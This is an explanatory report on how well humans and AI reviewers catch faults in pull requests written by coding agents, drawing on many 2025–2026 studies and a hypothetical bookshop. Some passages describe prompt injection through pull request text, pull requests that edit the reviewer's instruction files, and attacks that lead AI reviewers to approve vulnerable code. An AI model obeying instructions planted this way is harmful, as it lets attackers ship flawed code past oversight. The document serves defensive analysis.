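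Teams that use Agentic Workflows must also decide whether to let CI run an agent's code before a person has looked at it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes an optional token that lets a workflow trigger CI by pushing an empty commit, so developers don't have to start the tests by hand. The write job's earlier checks still apply. A team can also have the job turn a change to protected files into an issue for someone to review, which helps if the agent has edited the CI instructions.

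### Limits elsewhere

Other agents are limited in different ways. Replit's separate development database, for example, protects live data. Copilot's restriction to one branch doesn't protect that data if a team has given the agent a database password.

GitHub's tools for a developer's machine have weaker default restrictions than its cloud agent. Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal, needs the developer's approval to change files, run risky commands or leave the folder where it was started. But GitHub notes that people who let it work unattended typically grant it full permissions. The Copilot desktop app can put each session in its own worktree, which keeps parallel tasks from interfering with each other but doesn't stop the agent from reaching the developer's keys.

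In October 2026 GitHub released two further controls for these tools. One of them, assisted permissions, uses a language model to evaluate each request to run a command, open a file or visit a web address (GitHub, 2026). Requests that the model classes as clearly safe go ahead, and the user decides on the rest. This should reduce the number of prompts that users learn to approve without reading, but it makes safety depend on the model's judgement.

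The other control, local sandboxing, uses the operating system to restrict which files, networks and Git credentials the agent's commands can use. GitHub (2026) says organisations can require sandboxing and set policies that developers cannot weaken. If the bookshop's policy blocked access to the login keys, the agent's command to read them would fail even if the model had classified the command as clearly safe.

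## How well people review agent-written changes

Most platform limits still leave the final decision to a person who reads the diff. How much protection this gives depends on how often someone reads the diff and how many faults they notice. Researchers have counted reviews many times, with conflicting results, but have tested what reviewers catch much less often.

### How often a person looks

Several of the counts use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 of them, all from repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had only AI reviewers, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

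The results were different in repositories that also had human pull requests for comparison. In these, 71% of 9,616 agent pull requests had a recorded review, against 65% of 5,574 human ones. A human reviewer took part in 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. By this measure, people in these projects reviewed agents' work about as often as each other's, although about seven in ten pull requests of either kind had no recorded human reviewer.

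The 61% therefore comes mostly from the other repositories. Excluding the shared repositories leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, of which about 74% had no recorded review and about 10% had any human participation. Perhaps many of these projects belong to people who work alone with an agent and have no colleague to review its changes. The overall figure is a poor guide to teams that already review their code.

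People who took part in reviews also commented differently on agent pull requests. About a quarter of human comments on agent pull requests in the shared repositories were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on human pull requests. Someone who gives such instructions is supervising the work but may not have read the code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used a different collection and followed its repositories over time. The share of merged agent changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the steady rate for human changes. Developers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first, then begun reviewing it much as they review everyone else's.

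For 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only person who had examined the change was the invoker, the person who gave the agent its task. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Invokers know what they asked for, so they may be the first to notice that the agent did something else. They also want the task finished and may trust the result too readily. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

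### One pull request, several counts

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, but defined human review differently. They took 11,048 closed agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, removed those that only bots had reviewed, and called the other 9,799 human-reviewed. They read 364 of the merged ones by hand and, in 79.1%, saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or added a commit.

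| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agent pull requests in which a person visibly took part | 16% overall, 30% in repositories that also had human ones |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged agent changes without human review | Over 50% in mid-2025, about 14% by early 2026 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agent pull requests that only the invoker examined | 40.1% |
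| Peralta and colleagues | Closed agent pull requests left after removing those that only bots reviewed | 89% |
| Peralta and colleagues | Merged agent pull requests that changed after a reviewer's feedback or through a reviewer's own commits | 15.4% |

Suppose the bookshop's developer asks an agent to fix the date parser, reads every line of the diff, comments "looks good" and merges it. Duma and colleagues would count this as a human review, because their category includes remarks that short. Peralta and colleagues would count it as a merge without a feedback loop. Agarwal and colleagues' result would depend on whether they treated the developer as a reviewer of the agent's work or as the author of the change. They report that this choice determines whether agents' changes get more independent review than human changes or less.

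If the developer had read the diff just as carefully but merged it without a comment, Duma and colleagues would have recorded no review. They note that maintainers may inspect a change and leave no trace. Their method could also overcount review, since a colleague who tells an agent to fix the formatting without opening a file would count as a human participant. A team that wants to know whether people read its agents' changes would do better to have reviewers write down what they checked.

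### Do reviewers get used to agents?

A reviewer who has approved many harmless changes from an agent may read the next one less carefully, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11,429 reviews from the AIDev dataset, written over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests.

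The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The rise between the first and second halves was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, as one would expect from a gradual trend. About half the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often.

Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think that changes waited longer in a queue and that people then spent less time inspecting them, though they had no record of how long anyone spent reading.

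They checked three other explanations:

- Time: reviewers might have grown more lenient simply because the months passed. For each of 343 reviewers, the researchers fitted a model that predicted approval from both the date and the number of earlier reviews. The number of earlier reviews mattered and the date hardly did.
- Size: later changes might have been smaller and easier to approve, but the median size stayed about the same.
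- General leniency: reviewers might have started to approve everything more often. In the same repositories, however, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' rose.

These checks don't rule out a more reassuring explanation. A reviewer might learn which changes an agent handles well, and the people giving it tasks might learn to ask for those. Approvals would then rise with experience, and only for agents, as they did in the data. The agents may also have improved. The check on dates should partly account for that, but each person's experience also grows over time, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of better agents with as few as ten reviews. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that approving more changes was rational if quality rose.

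They favour habituation over learned trust as the explanation because reviewers left fewer comments as approvals rose. In their view, a reviewer who had merely learned to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before. This doesn't seem decisive, because reviewers who find less wrong would write fewer comments even if they read just as carefully.

A September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case a little further. It studied the same 400 reviewers and confirmed the gradual rise in approvals. But across 10,104 of their comments, none of four measures of usefulness declined with experience: variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code and requests for action. Where the wording did change, it mostly followed the rise in approvals, so a team couldn't use it as an early warning. The analysis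 can't show how carefully reviewers read the changes they approved without comment.

Some evidence suggests that more trust was justified, at least for Codex. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that developers reverted 6.1% of those by Codex, about half the rate for human ones. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues read, a reviewer's contribution was visible in only 1 of Codex's 167 merged changes. The low revert rate could mean that Codex's code needed little correction, or that nobody has noticed its faults yet.

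Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between rising approvals and their own finding that fewer agent changes go unreviewed, but both could be true. The habituation data end in July 2025, roughly when the fall in unreviewed changes begins. The two findings also concern different things, because a project can require a review of every change and still get quick, shallow reviews from overloaded reviewers. All these figures come from public repositories and mostly from 2025 agents, so they may not describe a company that uses the stronger agents of late 2026.

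### What reviewers miss when nobody tells them what to look for

To measure what reviewers catch, researchers usually plant known faults in the code. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change with two security flaws. The change put sensitive data into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an old hash function that attackers can break quickly. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests.

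They assigned the participants to four groups. One received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these also had to work through a checklist. One checklist was general and based on OWASP's, while the other was short and tailored by the researchers to this change and its flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the data in the error message | Found the weak password protection |
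|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

One sentence of instruction greatly improved reviewers' detection of vulnerabilities, and checklists added no statistically significant improvement. Reviewers without instructions found 12% of the flaws they could have found, while instructed reviewers found 54%, a rate about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds (flaws found divided by flaws missed), not of probabilities.

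The reviewers' explanations suggest that many had been looking for something else. Reviewers who had no instructions and missed the error message most often said they had concentrated on other aspects, such as the structure of the code. For the password flaw, the most common reason was a lack of knowledge, which an instruction can't supply. Three thought that finding such problems was not their job. In an earlier experiment by Braz and other colleagues, many developers who had missed a well-known flaw found it once the researchers told them that there was one, which also suggests that attention matters.

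These rates probably don't apply directly to a working team. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it, and they reviewed unfamiliar code, which no agent had written, for a small donation to charity. A team's reviewers might do better because they know the project, or worse if they have twenty more changes waiting. But the flaws were of well-known kinds and nobody had disguised them, so the results are discouraging for any team that relies on review to stop an attacker. If the stranger's bug report persuades the bookshop's agent to store passwords with MD5, and the bookshop's reviewers do as well as the uninstructed group, about four in five would approve the change.

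Adding the instruction to every pull request would take almost no effort. It's less clear that it would keep working, because the participants saw it once and a reviewer at work would see it several times a day. It also wouldn't help much with an ordinary mistake like the bookshop's switch to month-first dates, since someone looking for security problems would have no reason to question it.

### Experiments with AI-written code

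Several newer experiments study code that an AI wrote, or that people believe an AI wrote. In the one closest to an approval decision, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision labelled as the work of either a person or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the results, the label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with developers accepting more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

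In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and added an invented prompt. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference came from the label.

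Participants looked at labelled code for longer. They spent about 15 more seconds on one 25-line passage, an increase of 60%, but the label made little difference on very short passages. It also did not change how far their eyes jumped from one point to the next, a distance that is longer when people skim than when they read line by line. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but they had read it in the same way for longer. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not count how many people found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

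Two smaller experiments described by Rahman and colleagues suggest that labeling code as machine-written can affect how people review it. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair generated code, and those who knew where it came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written. Taken together with the result from Singh and colleagues, a label seems to be a weak safeguard.

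People who write code with an AI assistant also tend to overlook flaws that nobody has mentioned. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which only two participants caught such flaws in the generated code. The other twelve either didn't check for security or accepted code that still contained vulnerabilities. The paper records one participant who saw at once that a page for editing profiles let any user change anybody else's. One of the two who caught flaws had simply asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns.

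None of these experiments planted faults in complete pull requests from a coding agent and counted how many the reviewers caught, which is the number a team would most like to have. Until someone measures it, the rates from Braz and colleagues are a rough substitute, though Singh and colleagues warn that people judge complex code less reliably.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than observed behavior suggests. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they required more evidence for an AI-written pull request than for a human one. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human one. But by June 2025, the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed were approving agents' changes more readily than human ones. The two studies covered different people, and some of the survey respondents may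 well be as strict as they say. Still, the survey is better evidence of how reviewers want to work than of how they actually work.

### More changes, larger changes and code that looks right

An agent can produce a change in minutes, but a person still has to read it. Suppose the bookshop's senior developer has two hours a day for reviews. That allows half an hour each for four pull requests, but only five minutes each for 24, so the developer has to skim, let changes wait or approve some unread.

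A rough formula shows how much volume matters. If a team accepts N changes for review, a fraction f of them contain a flaw, and reviewers catch a fraction d of the flawed ones, then

flaws that reach the main branch = N × f × (1 − d).

In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, asking reviewers to pay attention to security cut the share who missed the weak password protection from 79% to 38%. A team that gained as much from the same instruction and then doubled its number of changes would miss almost as many flaws as before. Better agents can offset some of this increase by lowering f. But if an agent makes half as many mistakes per change as a person and submits four times as many changes, twice as many flaws arrive for review, and reviewers have less time for each change.

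Agents' changes can also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. The paper also describes how work has shifted from the contributor to the reviewer. Contributors used to have to understand a change in order to write it, but now the reviewer may be the first person to try. Some open-source projects have responded with rules. Of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, 118 had a policy on AI contributions, and about three quarters of those policies required a person to be involved.

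The size of a change affects how well people review it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites earlier research on human-written code, which found that the share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files. Larger agent changes are also merged less often, which suggests that reviewers reject some of the changes they can't follow. Rejecting those changes is sensible, but it doesn't protect against flaws in short ones.

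Security work shows a similar pattern. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests from agents. Developers took longer to review these than other agent pull requests and merged them less often, so they seem more cautious when they can see that security is involved. But rejection was more strongly associated with complexity and wordiness than with explicit security topics. An attacker would presumably keep a planted weakness short and describe it as something routine.

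Agents' code may be especially likely to pass a quick reading. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares almost 800,000 human-written functions with AI versions written from the same descriptions. The AI versions were about half as long, had about half as many branches, and followed regular patterns. Complexity often prompts reviewers to look closer, but it is a poor guide to faults in such simple code. The paper recommends looking instead for missing input checks and insecure defaults. A missing check is hard to see in a diff because there is no line to object to. The study compared single functions, not whole pull requests, so an agent's work on a large project may look different.

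*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of agents. Their most common concern, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Twelve feared losing their understanding of the code, which would make them worse reviewers.

A reviewer often needs to know things that the diff doesn't contain. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the project outside the change, such as a function that the agent could have used. His method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. These references were more common in larger projects, and the pattern was similar for human pull requests. At the bookshop, the diff shows that the default order changed to month first, but a reviewer would notice the mistake only if they knew that the shop's orders arrive with the day first.

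### Smaller changes, better evidence and owners for sensitive files

The simplest remedy is to give reviewers less to read at a time. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers were more willing to work on an AI-written pull request if it was limited in scope and someone explained the reason for the change. If the bookshop's agent had submitted the settings file by itself, the one-line change to the date order would have been hard to overlook, and the two good changes could have been merged without it.

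Splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, however. Ten small pull requests may take longer to review than one large one, and a reviewer who sees only the pieces can miss a fault in how they fit together. Stopping agents from making unnecessary edits helps more, as does limiting how many pull requests may wait for review at once. Such a limit slows the agents to a pace that people can keep up with, but it gives up some of the speed that agents are used for.

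A contributor can also attach evidence that the change works, such as tests, an explanation or the results of a trial run, but an agent can produce all of these itself. The bookshop agent tested its change with 7/7/2026, which reads the same whether the day or the month comes first, so the test passed without showing that the agent had them the right way round. A test with 5/12/2026, chosen by someone who knew the orders, would have failed.

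In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure evidence of verification in 1,454 matched pairs of agent and human pull requests, mostly using a language model as the judge. They expected agents to leave more of their work unverified, but the agents scored better. They don't treat this as proof that agents verify more. The model's verdicts matched the human reference labels only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of evidence, below the 80% minimum they had set. Their two human raters also often disagreed. Adjusting for size, linked bug reports and included tests shrank the agents' advantage by between a third and three fifths. Part of the score apparently reflected how well a pull request was presented, and a hurried reviewer could also mistake good presentation for verification.

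The most useful evidence is therefore evidence the agent didn't choose. In the survey, 55% of respondents said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was sufficient grounds for approving an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one, and they relied less on test coverage. The original request is also useful. Fourteen of the 32 people in the eye-tracking experiment used the prompt during their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. A reviewer who knows that the bookshop's developer asked only for single-digit days has an immediate reason to question a change to the date order.

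A project can name owners for its login code, settings, CI instructions and files such as AGENTS.md, and send them every change that touches those files. Farrag cites earlier research in which modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. This is a correlation from human-written code, but it fits the bookshop's case, where the fault was obvious only to somebody who knew how orders arrive. The project can also tell owners what to look for, which made the largest difference in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

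Assigning owners to files brings back habituation, though, because the same few people repeatedly review the same kind of change. Yu and colleagues instead recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes, and taking a second look when one person has approved a long run of them. A team can combine the two approaches by keeping the list of owned files short and rotating the reviewers of everything else. If an owner's list grows to cover half the project, most of the changes they review will be routine, and they may overlook the one that needs their expertise.

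## AI reviewers and automatic approval

When people can't read everything that agents write, a second model can at least read it first. In a survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders, 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge (Pogorelec, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*, 2026).

### From comments to approvals

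An AI reviewer is a language model that assesses a proposed change. The simplest kind gets only the diff and the pull request's description. Others can also search the repository and run commands. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), the reviewer got the bug report, the repository with the change applied, and a shell in which it could write and run tests. It had to return a pass or a fail, along with its findings and any minor remarks.

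Copilot's reviewer on GitHub posts comments and an overview. Since 1 September 2026, the overview has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. According to GitHub, this assessment doesn't count towards merge requirements. But the same update lets administrators allow Copilot to submit an approval, which does count.

Suppose the bookshop requires one approval, and Copilot finds nothing wrong with the agent's change to the date parser. If Copilot can only comment, the merge stays blocked until a person approves it. If Copilot's approval counts, the developer can merge the change even if no person has read it.

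Copilot approvals are off by default. A company can forbid them everywhere or leave the choice to the administrators of each organisation or repository. A repository's administrators can also list the file paths that Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's. This stops anyone from getting a harmless version approved and then adding something else.

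According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer now also gives full reviews to pull requests from Copilot cloud agent, which previously got limited ones. A team that turns on approvals could therefore presumably have one part of Copilot write a change and another approve it.

### The case for AI review

The clearest advantage of AI reviewers is that they can look at every pull request. Most of the agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues counted had no recorded review. GitHub has also removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines on the pull requests that Copilot reviews. A person would probably skim a change of that size, but a model that can accept it doesn't necessarily review it well.

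AI review is also fast and cheap. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at its default effort setting took a median of 39 seconds per review and cost about nine cents on average. The bookshop's senior developer, who has two hours a day for reviews, can't match that speed or cost.

A model doesn't get tired or bored by its twentieth review of the day, and it gets a fresh instruction to look for security problems each time. Its reviews can still be shallow. At the lowest effort setting, Opus passed 18 of 90 patches (proposed code changes) without producing any reasoning first, and six of those were wrong.

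*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can fully replace human inspection. Part of its evidence is that by late 2025, top agents had resolved more than 70% of the tasks on a public leaderboard for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, and agents have improved since. But fixing a bug is a different task from finding the fault in someone else's fix. The benchmark's tests are also lenient. Shen and colleagues found that stricter tests reject 18.6% of the patches that pass the standard ones.

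### Measured accuracy

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, tested review tools on 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Half contained problems that developers had identified and fixed during the original review, and half had no known problems. The two main measures were:

precision = correct findings ÷ all findings reported

recall = known problems found ÷ all known problems

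The best combination, the tool PR-Review with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 17% and a recall of 23%. It reported an average of 1.3 findings per pull request, of which 1.1 were false alarms. It did better on problems that affect how software behaves rather than how it is structured, finding 41% of them.

These results are harsh partly because the tools were scored against the original human reviews, so a real problem that the reviewers had missed usually counted as a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues reduced this problem by removing pull requests with faults that were found later. The models are also from 2025 and well behind current ones.

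Shen and colleagues tested newer models on a harder kind of fault. They took 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings in November 2026.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
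|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

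Every setting let through at least 45% of the wrong patches. To see what that means for a team, let w be the share of incoming changes that are wrong, m the share of wrong changes that the reviewer accepts and a the share of correct changes that it rejects. Then

share of accepted changes that are correct = (1 − w)(1 − a) ÷ [(1 − w)(1 − a) + wm].

If one change in six is wrong, review by Opus at medium effort raises the share of correct changes among those accepted from 83% to 91%, so about one in every eleven changes the team merged would still be wrong. That is an improvement for nine cents, but not a good reason for the team to stop reading the changes.

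The true miss rate may be lower, because the stricter tests sometimes check for behaviour that the bug report doesn't require. Shen and colleagues used an AI model to classify the wrong patches on this point. It classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the report in only 6 of the 55 cases, and as not required in 32. The sample also contained no patches that failed the ordinary tests, which would presumably have been easier to catch.

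False alarms look far more common in SWR-Bench than in this experiment, mostly because the two studies counted different things. Zeng and colleagues counted every mistaken comment, while Shen and colleagues counted only mistaken rejections and told the reviewer not to fail a patch over style. A team will notice mistaken comments if it uses AI comments, and mistaken rejections if it lets AI block merges.

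Evidence from everyday use is consistent with the SWR-Bench results. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. Some of the rejected comments were correct but redundant or outside the scope of the change, so the false-alarm rate was lower, but developers still had to read every comment.

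Good findings also have to lead to better code. In *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026), one company's model wrote a fix, another company's model reviewed it, and the first model revised it. In 40 completed runs, the review never changed whether the fix passed a set of hidden tests. This is weak evidence against AI review, because the reviewer saw only an extract of the diff, had no tools and could write only a short answer. For nine of the 12 bugs, the models also received only the title of the bug report.

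*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a less restricted comparison on 44 tasks. Agents solved 33 before an ordinary review pass and 32 after it, and the pass took about ten minutes on average. A reviewer that is allowed to edit the code can evidently break a correct fix as well as repair a faulty one.

### Text that the proposer controls

An AI reviewer has to read the pull request, so whoever wrote it supplies much of the reviewer's prompt. They can plant an instruction there, as happened in the Azure DevOps attack. Ordinary persuasion can also sway the reviewer. If the bookshop's agent writes in its description that the change "restores the standard date order", a human or AI reviewer who doesn't know how the shop's orders arrive may accept that.

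The proposer can also influence the reviewer's standing instructions. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviewer follows guidance in files such as AGENTS.md and REVIEW.md, and it now reads them from the proposed branch instead of the branch that would receive the change. This lets a team test new guidance before merging it, but it also lets a pull request change the instructions for its own review.

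A team that uses Copilot approvals can reduce this risk by leaving every instruction file off the list of paths that Copilot may approve. A person would then have to approve any pull request that edits an instruction file. Copilot's comments on that pull request might still reflect the edited instructions, so the person shouldn't rely on those comments.

Attackers can also lead AI reviewers to approve vulnerable code, as Gong, Zhang and colleagues found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (October 2026).

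GitHub runs Copilot's reviews behind a firewall by default, which could stop a hijacked reviewer from sending private code to an outside server. The firewall doesn't make the reviewer's verdict any more likely to be right. It also doesn't work on machines that a team runs itself, where reviews go ahead without it.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

It seems natural to make up for one reviewer's misses by adding another. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same faults. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of faults that each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. Then

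share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

Suppose one reviewer misses 40% of faults and the other misses 30%. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. If the misses are independent, the two together miss

0.4 × 0.3 = 12%.

With a correlation of 0.5, they miss

0.12 + 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 23%.

The second reviewer still helps, but far less than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent. It would miss about 58% of the faults that get past the first reviewer, instead of 30%. In the worst case, with a correlation of about 0.8, the weaker reviewer would miss every fault that the stronger one misses, which is 30% of all faults, and so would add nothing.

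Some correlation is almost unavoidable, because a fault that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for others. Using the same model to write and review code probably adds more. If a model has learned from American software to put the month first in dates, it may make the bookshop's mistake when writing code and then miss it in review.

Shen and colleagues found that such shared errors may come partly from models remembering official fixes from their training data. They asked Opus to write the official Django fixes from the bug reports alone. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that weren't in the reports, so it had very likely seen many of these fixes in training. When Opus seemed to use its memory of the official fix in a review, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. It is uncertain whether memory caused this difference, because the bugs Opus remembered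 may have differed in difficulty, and Opus itself classified which reviews involved memory. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so switching to another company's model may not remove this kind of error.

A person and a model probably share fewer mistakes than two models do, at least if they work separately. A reviewer who starts with Copilot's verdict that a change is ready may read the diff less critically and miss more of the problems Copilot missed. Reading the diff before the verdict takes no extra time.

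### Running the code

An AI reviewer that can run the code doesn't have to rely on the proposer's description of it, but permission to run code doesn't guarantee a useful test. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a coding agent that judged 300 short programs. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 26 (18%) of the 143 correct ones. In 168 cases it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that, and it ran the original program as given only once.

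Tests that run the right code can still check the wrong thing. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models did 21,800 reviews, and in at least 94% of them the models' own tests ran and exercised the code. Counting only those reviews changed no result by more than two percentage points, so broken tests can't explain most of the reviewers' errors.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) reports that a reviewer given structured but unchecked evidence caught more faults but also rejected more correct changes. The paper proposes checking the evidence first. A model-generated test counts only if it fails on the code as it was before the change, which shows that the test detects the original bug.

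At the bookshop, a test could require the parser to read 5/12/2026 as 5 December. The old code fails this test because it can't handle single-digit days, so the test qualifies. The agent's branch also fails it, by returning 12 May, which gives the reviewer solid evidence of a fault. The agent's own test with 7/7/2026 would also qualify, but the branch would pass it, so the rule doesn't guarantee a well-chosen test. The rule also doesn't cover damage to something that used to work, because detecting that requires a test that passes on the old code and fails on the new.

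Running tests takes more time and computing power than reading a diff, and the reviewer's machine needs the same limits on secrets and network access as the CI machine.

### What rule-based scanning adds

Static analysis examines code without running it. CodeQL, the static analysis tool that scans Copilot cloud agent's work, builds a model of the code and queries it. Since June 2026, GitHub has run the same checks on code from other companies' agents, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026).

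Rule-based checks give the same result on the same code, and a persuasive pull request description has no effect on them. They therefore make different mistakes from a language model, as a second check needs to. But they find only faults that somebody has written a rule for, so they miss ones like the bookshop's date order.

GitHub offers a model-based scanner, AI Scan, alongside its rule-based scanner, CodeQL. AI Scan became generally available for pull requests on 15 October 2026, and GitHub began a public preview for whole repositories later that month. It covers languages that CodeQL doesn't, such as PHP. Suppose the bookshop's website has a PHP search page that inserts a visitor's words directly into a database command. A visitor could type words that change the command, an attack called SQL injection. CodeQL would not examine the page, but AI Scan could flag it and suggest a fix. According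 to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026), AI Scan can also find problems that rules miss in languages CodeQL does cover.

According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), AI Scan's findings are advisory and can't block a merge, and the scanner skips pull requests from forks. Keeping the findings advisory is cautious, since the tool can raise false alarms. But if a team has turned on Copilot approvals, it has the odd result that Copilot's approval can help a change merge despite a warning from AI Scan.

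The rules now also cover some mistakes in software that uses language models. GitHub's release notes for CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026) announced a query for JavaScript and TypeScript that looks for system prompt injection, where outside text can get into the standing instructions an application gives its model. If the bookshop built a chatbot and put customers' messages into those instructions, the query might catch the mistake. The query checks the shop's own code and doesn't protect an AI reviewer from text in a pull request.

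Zeng and colleagues tested a tool that added raw static-analysis reports to the model's prompt. Its precision averaged under 3%, with more than six false alarms per pull request, much worse than a simple prompt without the reports. A team would probably do better to filter the reports first, or to keep the static-analysis findings separate from the model's, as GitHub does.

Software still needs monitoring after release, whichever kind of scan is used. Pogorelec cites a New Relic study in which AI-generated code caused nearly twice as many critical runtime problems as peer-reviewed code written by engineers. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of peer review, but some of these problems appear only under real traffic, which a scan before the merge can't reproduce.

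### A second model, and a person for sensitive files

Zeng and colleagues had a model merge several AI reviews and discard the points it judged mistaken, which raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, by up to 44%. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), one model criticises another's review. On a benchmark of real pull requests, different prompts for the two models raised the F1 score from 0.457 to 0.533, so a team may gain something from better prompts before it pays for another model.

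Choosing the second model from another family should reduce the overlap in their misses, for the reasons given above, though probably not to zero. The cost is more than a second bill. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 6% of correct changes and either can block a merge, then with independent errors they reject

1 − 0.94² ≈ 12%

between them. Developers who have to argue with two mistaken reviewers may start to override both.

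Human approval takes the most time, so it makes sense to require it where a mistake would do the most harm. The list of paths for Copilot approvals makes this possible. The bookshop could leave its settings, login and payment code off the list, so a person would have to review the change to the date order regardless of Copilot's confidence.

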